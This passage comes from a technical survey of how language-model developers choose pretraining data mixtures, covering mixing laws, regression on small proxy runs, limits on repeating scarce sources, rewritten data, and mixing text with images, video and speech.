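Counting mathematics errors double gives mathematics 2/9 of the total loss, or 22%. A plain mixture with 22% mathematics would have the same weighted loss, so perfect training on unlimited data would produce the same model. In a real run, the plain mixture would need 6.7 billion tokens of mathematics instead of 3.75 billion. The noise in each source's contribution to an update would also differ, because a smaller sample gives a rougher estimate of the best direction. For a simple regression problem in which the two sources share no features, the researchers proved that no change of mixture under a single learning rate can beat separately tuned rates on both sources at once.

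LARE, their automatic version, sets each coefficient in proportion to 1/√Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the current loss, then rescales the coefficients so that their average over all tokens stays at 1. The square root comes from a simplified classification problem, where the noise in the updates grows with the square root of the loss. Language models may not follow the same rule. In the experiment above, mathematics ended up with about 2.4 times the coefficient of general knowledge. This was close to the best fixed coefficients found by trial and error, so LARE made that search unnecessary there, although most of the reported results come from single runs.

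### Fitting a formula to small runs

Other methods try to predict the loss of a mixture before anyone trains on it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five different blends of program code and web text. After they subtracted a constant from each loss, its logarithm fell along a straight line as the source's weight rose. For m sources, they generalised this to

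Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁w₁ + tᵢ₂w₂ + … + tᵢₘwₘ)

Here cᵢ is the part of the loss on source i that the mixture can't remove, kᵢ sets the size of the rest, and tᵢⱼ describes how source j affects the loss on source i. Ye and colleagues avoided a power law because it would predict an infinite loss at a weight of zero, but a model that has never seen a source still predicts it moderately well from what it learned from other sources.

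Only the differences between the coefficients tᵢⱼ are meaningful. Because the weights sum to 1, adding the same number to every tᵢⱼ and dividing kᵢ by the exponential of that number changes nothing. A negative tᵢⱼ therefore doesn't by itself show that source j helps source i.

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer would use the formula. Suppose small runs on web text and code give

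L_web = 2.5 + exp(−w_web)

L_code = 1.0 + 0.5 exp(−5w_code)

and the target is the plain average of the two losses.

| Weight of code (invented example) | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.907 | 1.303 | 2.105 |
| 32% | 3.007 | 1.101 | 2.054 |
| 50% | 3.107 | 1.041 | 2.074 |

The average is lowest when code's weight is about 32%. If the developer gives web text 80% of the target, the best weight for code drops to about 9% with the same formulas. When every kᵢ is positive, as here, the target has only one local minimum, so a computer can find it exactly.

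Ye and colleagues avoided fitting the formula on large models by chaining three predictions. They used one power law to extend each small run to more training steps and another to extend the results to a larger model, then fitted the mixing formula to the predicted results. An error at any stage carries into the next. Even so, the mixture they chose for a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens performed as well as the default mixture did with 48% more training steps.

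Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025), use a single law to predict the loss from the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the mixture weights. A developer can fit the law with a few small runs, then solve for the best weights at any planned size. The law must let size and mixture interact, because if it only added a term for model size to a term for the mixture, the best mixture would be the same for every model.

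The capacity theory described earlier gives a reason for an interaction. In the law that Li and colleagues derived from it, called CAMEL, each loss is a sum over hidden subjects that the sources cover in different proportions:

L = C + K₁/(u₁^α₁ M^β₁) + K₂/(u₂^α₂ M^β₂) + …

M is the size of the model and uᵢ is the share of subject i in the mixture. For two subjects with the same exponent α, the best shares satisfy

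u₁/u₂ = (K₁/K₂)^(1/(α+1)) × M^((β₂−β₁)/(α+1))

The best mixture depends on model size only if β₁ and β₂ differ. It then shifts towards the subject whose loss falls more slowly as models grow. With invented values of α = 0.5 and β₂ − β₁ = 0.1, that subject's share would rise from 30% to about 33% in a model ten times as large.

Li and colleagues fitted CAMEL for mid-training on mixture-of-experts models that use 12 to 150 million parameters per token. As model size increased, the best weight for reference works and textbooks rose, and the best weights for mathematics and code fell. They attribute this to larger models absorbing knowledge more efficiently. Under the two-subject formula, the shift could also occur because larger models solve more of the mathematics and code without extra data.

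They also made test scores the target. A separate S-shaped curve converts losses on more than 200 held-out collections into accuracy on each test. Fitting this curve takes little compute, because saved versions of the model from a single run supply many pairs of losses and scores. Training on different mixtures takes much more compute. The fit across mixtures was most accurate when most of the runs used the smallest and largest of the small models.

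### Regression on hundreds of small models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, relied on numbers instead of a theory of the loss. They worked with 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of texts, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures, scattered around the natural shares, and train a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the loss on web text from the mixture weights. The best one was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.
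3. Use the regression to score a very large number of new mixtures. A million predictions take less than ten seconds of processor time.
4. Average the 100 mixtures with the best predictions, and train the large model on the result.

Training the 512 small models took about 2% of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each, which is the same total number of tokens.

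Chen and colleagues built Olmix, the framework behind the Olmo 3 mixture, on the same plan. They objected that existing methods rested on design choices that nobody had justified or agreed on. According to *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026), Olmix replaces the decision trees with the exponential formula of Ye and colleagues, which allows an exact solution. It also limits each source to four passes in the final run. The limit matters because a small model trained briefly never runs out of a scarce source, while the large one may have to repeat it many times (see the next section). In Olmo 3, mathematical web pages slightly exceeded that limit.

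Developers add, drop and refilter sources for months before the final run, and each change makes the old search out of date. Olmix also reuses earlier mixtures to avoid repeating part of the search.

Baniecki and colleagues argue that the choice of small runs matters more than the choice of formula. RegMix and Olmix draw random mixtures around the natural shares. With hundreds of sources and a limit on each, nearly all such mixtures are similar, so the small models' scores hardly differ and the regression has little variation to fit.

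LinMix sets each source to either its limit or zero, except for one that takes the remainder. If there are four sources, each limited to 50%, filling them in the random order B, D, A, C gives a mixture of half B and half D, and the reverse order gives half C and half A. Each pair of runs therefore tests every source both at its limit and at zero. A linear regression then estimates each source's value, and the final mixture fills up the most valuable sources first.

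The researchers split web text into 288 combinations of topic and format and trained 1,024 small models for each way of sampling mixtures. On one test, mixtures drawn around the natural shares changed the small models' loss only a fifth as much as LinMix mixtures did. If the noise is the same, a signal one-fifth as large needs about 25 times as many runs for the same precision. No regression fitted to the mixtures drawn around the natural shares ranked new mixtures well. The highest rank correlation was 0.39, where 1 means a perfect ranking. When the researchers split the text into only 24 topics, every combination of sampling method and regression worked.

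The same weakness may affect a result in *RegMix*. A linear fit suggested that philosophy papers lowered the loss on every other source, and Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that sources interact in ways people can't foresee. But philosophy papers are well under 1% of the Pile, and their weight probably varied little between runs, which makes their coefficient in the fit hard to estimate.

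Small runs can also add up to a lot of compute. Baniecki and colleagues used proxy models with 100 million parameters for a model with 4 billion. Training 512 of these proxies took about 1,350 GPU-hours, compared with 1,700 for the large model. DeMix, another method from 2026, reduces the number of training runs by merging models. It trains a few models on the candidate sources, averages their parameters in different proportions, and tests each average as a stand-in for a model trained on that mixture. This works only to the extent that averaging parameters has the same effect as mixing data.

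### How large the gains are

The methods differ in their sources, tests and baselines, so each row below compares a method only with its own baseline.

| Method | Model trained | Training tokens | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 25 billion | The Pile's hand-chosen weights | Average of 14 tests: 45.1% to 46.8% |
| RegMix | 1 billion | 25 billion | The Pile's hand-chosen weights | Average of 14 tests: 45.1% to 47.3% |
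| Mixing law of Ye and colleagues | 1 billion | 100 billion | Default RedPajama mixture | Equal to 48% more training steps |
| CAMEL | 55 billion, 1.2 billion in use per token | 20 billion, in mid-training | Best of several hand-designed mixtures | Weighted average of 7 tests: 49.6% to 53.2% |
| Olmix, as tested by Baniecki and colleagues | 4 billion | 80 billion | Natural shares | GSM8K: 21.4% to 29.4% |
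| LinMix | 4 billion | 80 billion | Natural shares | GSM8K: 21.4% to 33.7% |
| LARE | 1.5 billion | 240 billion | Same mixture, all errors counted equally | Average of 5 tests: 21.4% to 29.3% |

Some of these gains depend heavily on the baseline. Liu and colleagues also trained a model only on the Pile's web pages, which required no search for mixture weights. It reached 46.8%, level with DoReMi and half a point below RegMix. They took DoReMi's weights from the DoReMi paper and rescaled them to the 17 sources still available, which may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage.

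Other gains come largely from one test. In the CAMEL comparison, a mixture chosen with the formula of Ye and colleagues scored 51.9% on the weighted average of seven tests, 1.3 points below CAMEL's mixture. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, CAMEL's mixture scored 45.1% against 35.3%, a difference of 16 problems. The two mixtures were within half a point of each other on four of the other tests, and CAMEL's did 2.2 points better on a Chinese exam and 2.1 points worse on hard mathematics.

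In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods reliably beat the simplest rule, which is to weight every source equally. They trained models with 160 million parameters on various combinations of sources from a public dataset. Every earlier method they tested did worse than equal weights on at least one combination, by as much as 6.9 points of perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better), even though some of the methods used extra training runs.

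Their own method, also called *Aioli*, re-estimates how the sources affect one another and adjusts the weights throughout the run. It beat equal weights on all six combinations, but only by 0.27 points on average. In a second experiment, the researchers learned weights on a short run and used them in a longer one. Letting Aioli adjust those weights during the longer run improved the result in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average.

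Equal weights were the worst rule for T5, whose labelled tasks varied greatly in size. They make sense for a few large sources when the developer cares about all of them equally. For Olmo 3, they would have given Wikipedia and Wikibooks a sixth of the training run, or roughly 270 passes over the same text. Papers on later methods therefore mostly compare them with natural shares or hand-made mixtures, which leaves the challenge from *Aioli* partly unanswered.

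The newer results confirm that a search can backfire. When Baniecki and colleagues used RegMix to choose a mixture for mathematics, GSM8K accuracy was 13.5%, well below the 21.4% with natural shares. Olmix improved mathematics but left programming slightly worse, at 30.2% against 30.4%. LinMix beat natural shares on every test they reported. However, they ran the two rival methods, RegMix and Olmix, themselves and had to choose new sampling settings because the usual ones failed with so many sources. They also trained only one large model per mixture, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

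### Whether small models rank mixtures correctly

RegMix assumes that data mixtures rank in the same order for small and large models, so the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. It doesn't assume that the losses are the same, since a small model has a higher loss on almost everything. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on 64 new mixtures, using models 1,000 times as large as the small ones and trained for 25 times as long. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders was 0.97.

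That result is impressive, but random mixtures make the task easier because they differ more in quality. The best and worst of the 64 models were 14.6 points apart on one test and 4.2 apart on average. A method can separate good mixtures from bad ones and still misjudge which of the good ones is best. Mistakes near the best mixture do little harm, though. In the invented example above, using 50% code instead of 32% raises the average loss by only 0.02.

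In the CAMEL experiment, a mixture chosen on small models and used unchanged scored 51.4%, compared with 53.2% for the mixture adjusted for model size. Part of this gap comes from differences in method and from the mix of tests, so it is only a rough measure of the effect of ignoring model size. The unchanged mixture still did better than the hand-designed one, which scored 49.6%.

Weights are harder to choose for sources of facts that a model has to memorise. Because of the thresholds described in the section on capacity, a small model may learn nothing from a source that a large model would learn well. The source then gets no credit in the small model's score. The main RegMix test used loss on web text, which falls gradually, so its high correlation is weak evidence that the method works for rare facts.

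Baniecki and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which small models agreed better with large ones when the small models were trained with a lower learning rate. In Baniecki and colleagues' own tests, a regression fitted to models with 30 million parameters ranked mixtures for models with 100 million. The correlation was at least 0.95 for the LinMix mixtures but at most 0.42 for mixtures near the natural shares, so an apparent failure to transfer can come from a poor choice of small runs.

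### Whether the formula fits mixtures nobody has tried

Ye and colleagues checked their exponential formula on three sources by fitting it to 24 mixtures and predicting the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on program code, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Guessing the midpoint of the observed range would have given errors of 0.876, 0.133 and 0.105. A formula with more coefficients did slightly better on code and web pages, so these results don't establish that the exponential form is the right one.

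All the mixtures came from an evenly spaced grid, and most of the eight probably lay between mixtures the researchers had already tried. Prediction is harder when the best mixture lies outside the range of the small runs. LinMix largely avoids this problem because its final mixture has the same form as the mixtures it tests.

Liu and colleagues objected to mixing laws because, in their small runs, the loss on most sources didn't follow any simple curve in the source's own weight. This doesn't refute the formula of Ye and colleagues, which uses the weights of all the sources together. But Liu's decision trees predicted how mixtures would rank on large models better than a linear regression did, with a correlation of 0.97 against 0.88. Baniecki and colleagues found no such advantage once they spread out the mixtures used in the small runs, so a flexible method may partly make up for poorly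 spread mixtures.

The smooth formulas cannot represent a sudden threshold like those in the biography experiments. A curve fitted to runs below the threshold will give an estimated value near zero for the source.

### Whether the target stands for what the developer wants

Liu and colleagues compared the losses of their 64 larger models with the models' test scores. Loss on ordinary web pages predicted those scores better than loss on Wikipedia, even though Wikipedia is an obvious target for a developer who wants a knowledgeable model and many tests draw on it. The correlation between web-page loss and scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, was close to 1. They suggest that web pages work well as a target because they cover so many subjects. Most of their tests concern common sense and reading, though, so a different set could favour a different target.

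A narrower target gives a more specialised mixture. For a 4-billion-parameter model, LinMix raised the share of programming languages when the target was code and lowered the share of both code and mathematics when the target was HellaSwag. The gains extended to related tests that LinMix had not used to choose the mixture. For example, the mixture chosen for GSM8K also raised accuracy on a harder mathematics test from 16.2% to 26.6%. Baniecki and colleagues chose a separate mixture for each target, so the results don't show that a single model could achieve all the gains.

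CAMEL lets the developer balance several goals by setting a weight for each test. A mixture with a high weighted average can still do worse on one of the tests, as a later section shows for Olmo 3.

Optimising a mixture for one target can also favour a source that helps with that target but does harm elsewhere. When Baniecki and colleagues chose among 24 web topics for HellaSwag, four topics reached their limit of almost six times their natural share: health, home and hobbies, food, and adult content. The target measured only how well a model predicted the endings of everyday scenes, so the search did not account for any effect on the model's behaviour. Reweighting the loss carries the same risk, and Li and colleagues state that they did not test whether LARE increases the influence of harmful text.

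## How often scarce good data can be repeated

Most of the methods in the previous section assume that no source runs out, but the sources developers most want to upsample are usually small. Suppose a collection of 10 billion tokens goes into a training run of 5 trillion. At a weight of 0.2%, the model passes over the collection once, and errors on it hardly affect the total loss. At 10%, it makes 50 passes. The model learns more about this kind of text from the early repeats, but during later ones it mostly memorizes the documents' exact wording. It then overfits, meaning that its loss on these documents keeps falling while its loss on new text of the same kind rises.

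### Repeating a whole collection

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly repeated data loses value. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on samples of a web collection and always repeated the whole sample. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion.

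They fitted a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text. For U different tokens and r passes, it is

D′ = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R*))]

where R* came out at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the collection in fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and 40 passes are worth 14.9 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times. In this formula extra passes can become useless but never harmful, whereas some real runs did get worse. In models trained for 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through.

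Four passes became a common rule of thumb, and Olmix applies the same limit to each source. But the rule only describes how long repeated text can replace fresh text of the same kind. A developer who has used up a scarce source has no fresh text left from it, so another pass can be worthwhile even if the model learns much less from it than from the first. In the study that produced the four-pass figure, the lowest loss with 100 million tokens and plenty of compute came at roughly 20 to 60 passes.

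### Repeating one source in a mixture

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more usual case, in which scarce target data is repeated and abundant generic text isn't. They trained more than 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the target data was 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, and the rest was English web text. The number of passes over the German data that gave the lowest loss on new German text was as high as 15 to 20.

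They attribute this tolerance to the generic text, which keeps giving the model something new to learn and so limits how closely it fits the repeated documents. Their contrast with the older figure of four is weaker evidence, because that figure was the answer to a different question. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) provides better support. In its experiments, the repeated source made up 80% of the mixture. With 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical collection, a model with 520 million parameters did best at eight passes. Sixteen passes raised the loss by 0.52, even though that run was twice as long. In the German experiments, the best weight for 50 million tokens was 1.9% with a model of almost the same size. Those runs usually used about 100 training tokens per parameter, which makes this roughly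 20 passes. The texts differ, but the model with far more generic text tolerated far more repetition.

The law that Sedova and colleagues fitted discounts repeated target tokens with the formula for D′ and counts generic tokens in full. For a run of D tokens in which the target has weight w,

D_eff = (1 − w)D + τD′

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γw

Here τ is the value of a target token relative to a generic one, γw is a penalty for giving the target a large weight, and the other constants have the same roles as in earlier scaling laws. Raising w adds passes over the target but removes generic text. As D′ levels off, extra passes help less, and the best weight is the point beyond which they no longer make up for the lost generic text.

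A test of the law compared the mixtures it recommended with the best ones found. In the median case, the best mixture reached the same loss as the recommended one with 26% fewer tokens. For a law that treated repeats as fresh text, the best mixture needed 88% fewer. Discounting repeats therefore matters a great deal, but the recommendations are still rough. The law also can't describe overfitting during a run, because at a fixed weight D_eff never falls as training continues, while the measured loss sometimes rose.

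The best number of passes was higher for longer runs and smaller collections. In a mixture with two scarce sources, Wikipedia and scientific papers, it reached about 30 when both were a fifth of their normal size and stayed below 7 when both were five times as large. The number doesn't have to be exact, since a wide range of values gave almost the same loss.

### Whether larger models tolerate more passes or fewer

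In the German experiments, larger models reached lower losses but overfitted sooner, so the best number of passes fell as models grew. Wang and Kanamori found the same. When they trained a 520-million-parameter model for the number of passes that suited an 80-million-parameter one, its loss was 0.85 higher than necessary on medical papers and 2.49 higher on legal cases.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, reached a similar conclusion for web text of different quality. They sorted pages by classifier score into six buckets, from the top 5% to the bottom 20%, and trained 27 models on different blends. Their law adds up the information a model gains from each bucket:

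I = Σ f_d M_d log(K) × (1 − e^(−λR_d/log K))

M_d is the number of different tokens from bucket d, R_d is the number of passes over them, and K is the length of the run. The density f_d falls by about 60% from each bucket to the next. λ, the rate at which repeats lose value, rises with model size. The loss is a power law in I. This law predicted the losses of new blends and of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

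Liu and colleagues used it to recommend blends for a 500-billion-token collection whose top bucket holds 25 billion tokens. The numbers of passes below follow from their weights.

| Length of run | 1.2 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | 76% from the top bucket (9 passes) | 62% (7 passes) | 55% (7 passes) |
| 1 trillion tokens | 50% (20 passes) | 49% (20 passes) | 40% (16 passes) |

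In longer runs, the top bucket's share falls but the number of passes over it rises, as in the German experiments. At a fixed run length, both the share and the number of passes fall as models grow. These trends are predictions, and the search required each bucket to have at least as much weight as the one below it, which affects the exact values. Only one recommended blend was trained, for a model with 2.5 billion parameters, and it beat the standard blends.

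In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend when they kept the number of training tokens per parameter constant, so that larger models had longer runs. The best number of passes then rose slightly with model size. When they used the same run length for every model, it fell, as in the other studies. The disagreement over model size therefore comes mostly from how the experiments set run length. At a fixed run length, a larger model has more capacity to memorise accidental details but no more data to correct them. If the data grows with the model, the larger model can keep learning useful things for more passes.

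Developers usually train larger models on more tokens, so the design of Li and colleagues is closer to normal practice. It also suggests that developers could choose the number of repetitions with little compute, by finding the best number for a small model with the same ratio of tokens to parameters and treating it as a cautious estimate for the large one.

The studies still disagree on the best number of passes. Li and colleagues found optima of 5 to 6 for mathematics, 4 to 5 for code, and 3 to 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. The law of Sedova and colleagues gave 35 for a small model with a small sample of Wikipedia, and a mixture built on that figure worked well. Scarcity may explain part of the gap, since the scarce source's unique tokens equalled 2.5% to 10% of the run in the study by Li and colleagues and often well under 1% in the other. But Li and colleagues found that the amount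 of text hardly affected the optimum within their narrower range, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 30 passes to fewer than 7.

The type of text mattered most in their results. Sources with a lower loss tolerated more repetition, with a correlation of −0.94, though this is based on only four kinds of text. They attribute this to predictable text containing less noise for the model to memorise. Replacing fresh mathematics with up to four passes over a smaller sample did little harm, but Wikipedia got clearly worse after two, so the rule of four passes doesn't hold for every source. Models also tolerated more passes when the learning rate stayed high for longer.

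Olmo 3 was trained on an average of 4.5 passes over mathematical web pages and 3 over code, slightly below these optima. Moderate repetition of a source also seems to harm mostly the model's performance on that source. With the share of mathematics fixed, going from one pass over it to four barely changed the loss on news and scientific papers.

### Why small trials recommend too much of a good source

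A short trial with the same mixture weights as the full run makes fewer passes over every source. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, showed that this difference can badly mislead a developer. They mixed FineWeb, a large web collection, with 117 million tokens of WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, and looked for the weights that gave the lowest loss on new WikiText articles.

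In a trial of 234 million tokens, a model with 757 million parameters did best with 90% WikiText. That meant only 1.8 passes over WikiText, so repetition could do little harm. The same weight would mean 29 passes in the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, where the best weight was 15%, or 4.8 passes.

Their correction is to shrink the source along with the run. If the trial is a sixteenth as long and uses a sixteenth of the WikiText documents, the passes are

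(w × D/16) / (U/16) = wD/U

which is the same as in the full run.

| 757 million parameters | WikiText available | Best weight found | Passes this weight gives in the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trial, 234 million tokens | 117 million tokens | 90% | 29 |
| Subsampled trial, 234 million tokens | 7.3 million tokens | 10% | 3.2 |
| Full run, 3.74 billion tokens | 117 million tokens | 15% | 4.8 |

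At 124 million parameters, the best weight for WikiText was 35%, but the ordinary trial gave 100% and the subsampled trial gave 15%. The subsampled estimate was too low because a sixteenth of the source gives a small model too little to learn from. At 30 million parameters, the subsampled trial did worse than the ordinary one. Results for PubMed medical abstracts were much the same as for WikiText.

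The correction is most useful to a developer who can run trials at only one length. Zhou and colleagues also ran ordinary trials at two lengths and extrapolated the trend. The extrapolated WikiText weight was within 3 or 4 percentage points of the best one for both models, while the weight from subsampled trials was still 20 points off at 124 million parameters. Running both lengths uses about 19% of the full run's tokens for each mixture tested, compared with 6% for a single short trial.

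They then combined FineWeb with both WikiText and PubMed and measured the average loss on the two good sources.

| How they chose the mixture | 124 million parameters: web share, loss | 757 million parameters: web share, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampled trials at one length | 75%, 3.013 | 85%, 2.852 |
| Subsampled trials at two lengths | 57%, 2.930 | 65%, 2.770 |
| Subsampled trials at four lengths | 51%, 2.920 | – |
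| Each good source's best weight when mixed with web text alone | 30%, 2.943 | 65%, 2.775 |
| Best mixture found | 45%, 2.918 | 65%, 2.770 |

Subsampled trials at one length were not enough to find the best mixture of three sources. Trials at two lengths were enough for the larger model, although the resulting mixture's advantage over reusing the two-source weights, 0.005, is no larger than the differences between random seeds in other experiments. The subsampled trials still took much less compute, because finding the two-source weights had required full-length runs.

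Subsampling could still mislead for sources of facts that a model has to memorise. It keeps the number of passes the same, but the same share of the text then covers fewer facts. In the biography experiments, that change alone let models learn biographies they had otherwise failed to learn. A trial model might therefore learn facts from a source that the full model would never learn.

### Repeating the best documents or admitting worse ones

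A developer with too little good text can repeat it or loosen the filter to get more. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over RefinedWeb, the more loosely filtered collection from which DCLM-Baseline takes the top 10%. Repeating DCLM-Baseline gave better results at several compute budgets, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, provided that the researchers increased weight decay, a setting that pulls the parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation. On the largest model, doubling weight decay raised the average score on 22 tests after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over ten times as much DCLM-Baseline text would have scored 0.550.

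Sedova and colleagues got the opposite result when they repeated a very small selection. The top 1% of their web text was 26 million tokens. By 30 billion training tokens, its best loss was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for a selection drawn from the top 10%. Even at 10% of the training mix, the smaller set would have gone through about 115 passes by then, so this doesn't contradict a result for ten passes. Sedova and colleagues also measured loss on the text used to train the quality classifier, rather than test scores. Fang and colleagues expect the less strictly filtered collection to do better when data is much scarcer than compute.

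Repeating documents in proportion to their quality avoids an all-or-nothing choice. The formula of Liu and colleagues shows how such a scheme could work. One more token from bucket d adds information proportional to f_d e^(−λR_d/log K), so the best blend gives every repeated bucket the same value for its next token. That requires

R_d − R_(d+1) = (log K/λ) × ln(f_d/f_(d+1))

Each step up in quality justifies some extra passes over the data, but fewer for larger models. The recommended blend for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens uses 16 passes over the top 5% of pages, 5 over the next 15%, 2 over the next 20% and almost none over the rest.

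Fang and colleagues tested graded repetition on individual documents. They selected 138 billion of the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-Baseline and trained models with 7 billion parameters. They ranked each document by the worse of its positions on two lists, one ordered by classifier score and the other by the document's number of copies in the collection.

| Selection | Average of 22 tests | MMLU |
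|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Best documents, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| Up to four copies, more for better documents | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Best documents, four copies each | 44.6 | 38.5 |

Repeating text had no benefit when there was so much to choose from. With the pool cut to 280 billion tokens, about twice what the run needed, the graded scheme worked best. Olmo 3's web collection was also nearly twice as large as the amount used in training, which suits Ettinger and colleagues' choice of graded repetition. Any such scheme also multiplies the classifier's mistakes, because it repeats a page that scores well only for its formal style as often as a good page.

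### Rewriting text instead of repeating it

Another way to get more from a scarce source is to have a language model rewrite it, repeating its facts in different words. The short factual lines added to the Wikipedia biographies in the capacity experiments were a simple version of this. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared many kinds of rewriting. They took FineWeb pages with high educational scores, had a small model rewrite them, and trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original.

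| Training text | Average of 12 tests (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Original educational pages only | 11.8 |
| DCLM, the best unrewritten collection | 13.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

Nearly every kind of rewriting improved on the original pages alone, but only some beat DCLM. Turning pages into problems, tables or questions with answers helped more than rephrasing them. The tests include school mathematics and questions about tables, so some of the gain may come from training on similar formats.

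A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters did as well as one with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8), so rewriting can be done with less compute. Niklaus and colleagues also found that the quality of the pages they rewrote mattered little as long as the original text in the other half of the mixture was good. Rewriting might therefore make use of pages that a filter would reject, though false claims can survive rewriting and the model can add errors.

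None of these comparisons is between training on a rewritten page and training on the original page a second time, so they don't show how many repeats rewriting can replace. Rewriting probably has a limit too. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kazdan and colleagues in which documents that repeated the same meaning in different words also caused overfitting.

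## Mixing text with images, video and audio

Developers who run short of good text can also add images, video and recorded speech, which are plentiful. Many recent models train on them from the start. Each of these kinds of data is called a modality, and in the mixture it is one more source with its own weight. But the loss in the first section is defined for sources made of tokens, and images don't come in that form.

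### How a picture enters the loss

One solution is to turn images and speech into tokens. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, used software that compresses an image into 1,024 codes, each from a list of 8,192. Similar software turned each second of speech into 50 codes. The codes are added to the vocabulary, and the model predicts codes and words with the same loss, so the formula for a mixture still holds. But images take up a lot of tokens. If an image has a 20-token caption, 98% of the predictions in that example are of image codes.

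A second method leaves images out of the loss. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) cut each picture into patches and used a single layer to turn the pixels of each patch into a vector, which the model processed in place of a word. There is still only one objective, predicting text, so a picture matters only if it helps to predict the words after it. The patches count towards the mixture weight and use compute, even though the model never predicts them.

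The third method adds a separate loss for generating images. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, combined next-token prediction with flow matching, which trains a model to turn noise into a picture. An existing image encoder converts the picture into a list of numbers z₀. Training blends these with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

where t is a random number between 0 and 1. The model has to predict z₀ − ε, the direction from the noise to the picture, and the image loss is the squared error of this prediction. The total is

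L = L_text + 3 L_image

The text and image losses have different units. The text loss is a negative log-probability, while the size of the image loss depends on the encoder. Switching to an encoder that produces larger numbers can raise the image loss without making images more important. The developer therefore has to choose the coefficient. Tong and colleagues set it to 3, compared with 6 in Transfusion, the earlier design they adapted.

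They also tested a scheme that continually rescales the two loss terms to the same size. With their preferred encoder and the same data mixture, a score for image generation rose from 0.570 to 0.612, while text perplexity rose from 15.06 to 15.36, or about 0.02 in loss. "A single objective" can therefore mean one loss on everything, one loss on text alone, or a sum of losses whose balance the developer sets separately from the mixture weights.

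### The first law of competition and synergy

Aghajanyan and colleagues ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including program code and written formulas for molecules. For an equal mixture of modalities i and j, they fitted the law

L = (Lᵢ + Lⱼ)/2 − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the losses of models trained on one modality each, N is the number of parameters and D is the combined number of tokens. C is the largest reduction in loss that the two modalities can gain from being trained together. The last two terms are the loss added by sharing a model, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. If C exceeds this added loss, there is synergy, and the joint model has a lower average loss than two separate ones. Otherwise, the modalities compete.

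For speech and text, the fitted law predicted that the least compute at which competition and synergy balance would be reached with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it crossed from competition to synergy. The prediction was impressive because the fits used models with at most 6.7 billion parameters, but it was tested on only one pair. The form of the law also guarantees that any pair with a positive C will cross over at some size.

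The law describes the average of two losses, so one modality could improve while the other gets worse. The two also don't necessarily improve at the same time during training. In one run of a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the loss on speech stopped falling for about 15,000 steps. Such stalls were less common in larger models, which fits the capacity theory.

### Separating pictures from their captions

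Most image collections come with captions, so adding images to a mixture usually adds a new kind of text as well. Tong and colleagues tested the effect of each. Their baseline model used 1.5 billion parameters per token and was trained on 520 billion tokens of web text. They trained other models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens.

| Added to 520 billion tokens of web text | Loss on new web text, compared with text alone |
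|---|---|
| Video without any text | Slightly lower |
| Images with captions from the web | Highest of the mixtures |
| Video, captioned images and video labelled with actions | Slightly higher |

All three additions did some harm on a private collection of notes, which was less like the training text, and their ranking was the same. Video did less harm than captioned photographs, which suggests that pictures themselves don't hurt the model's performance on text.

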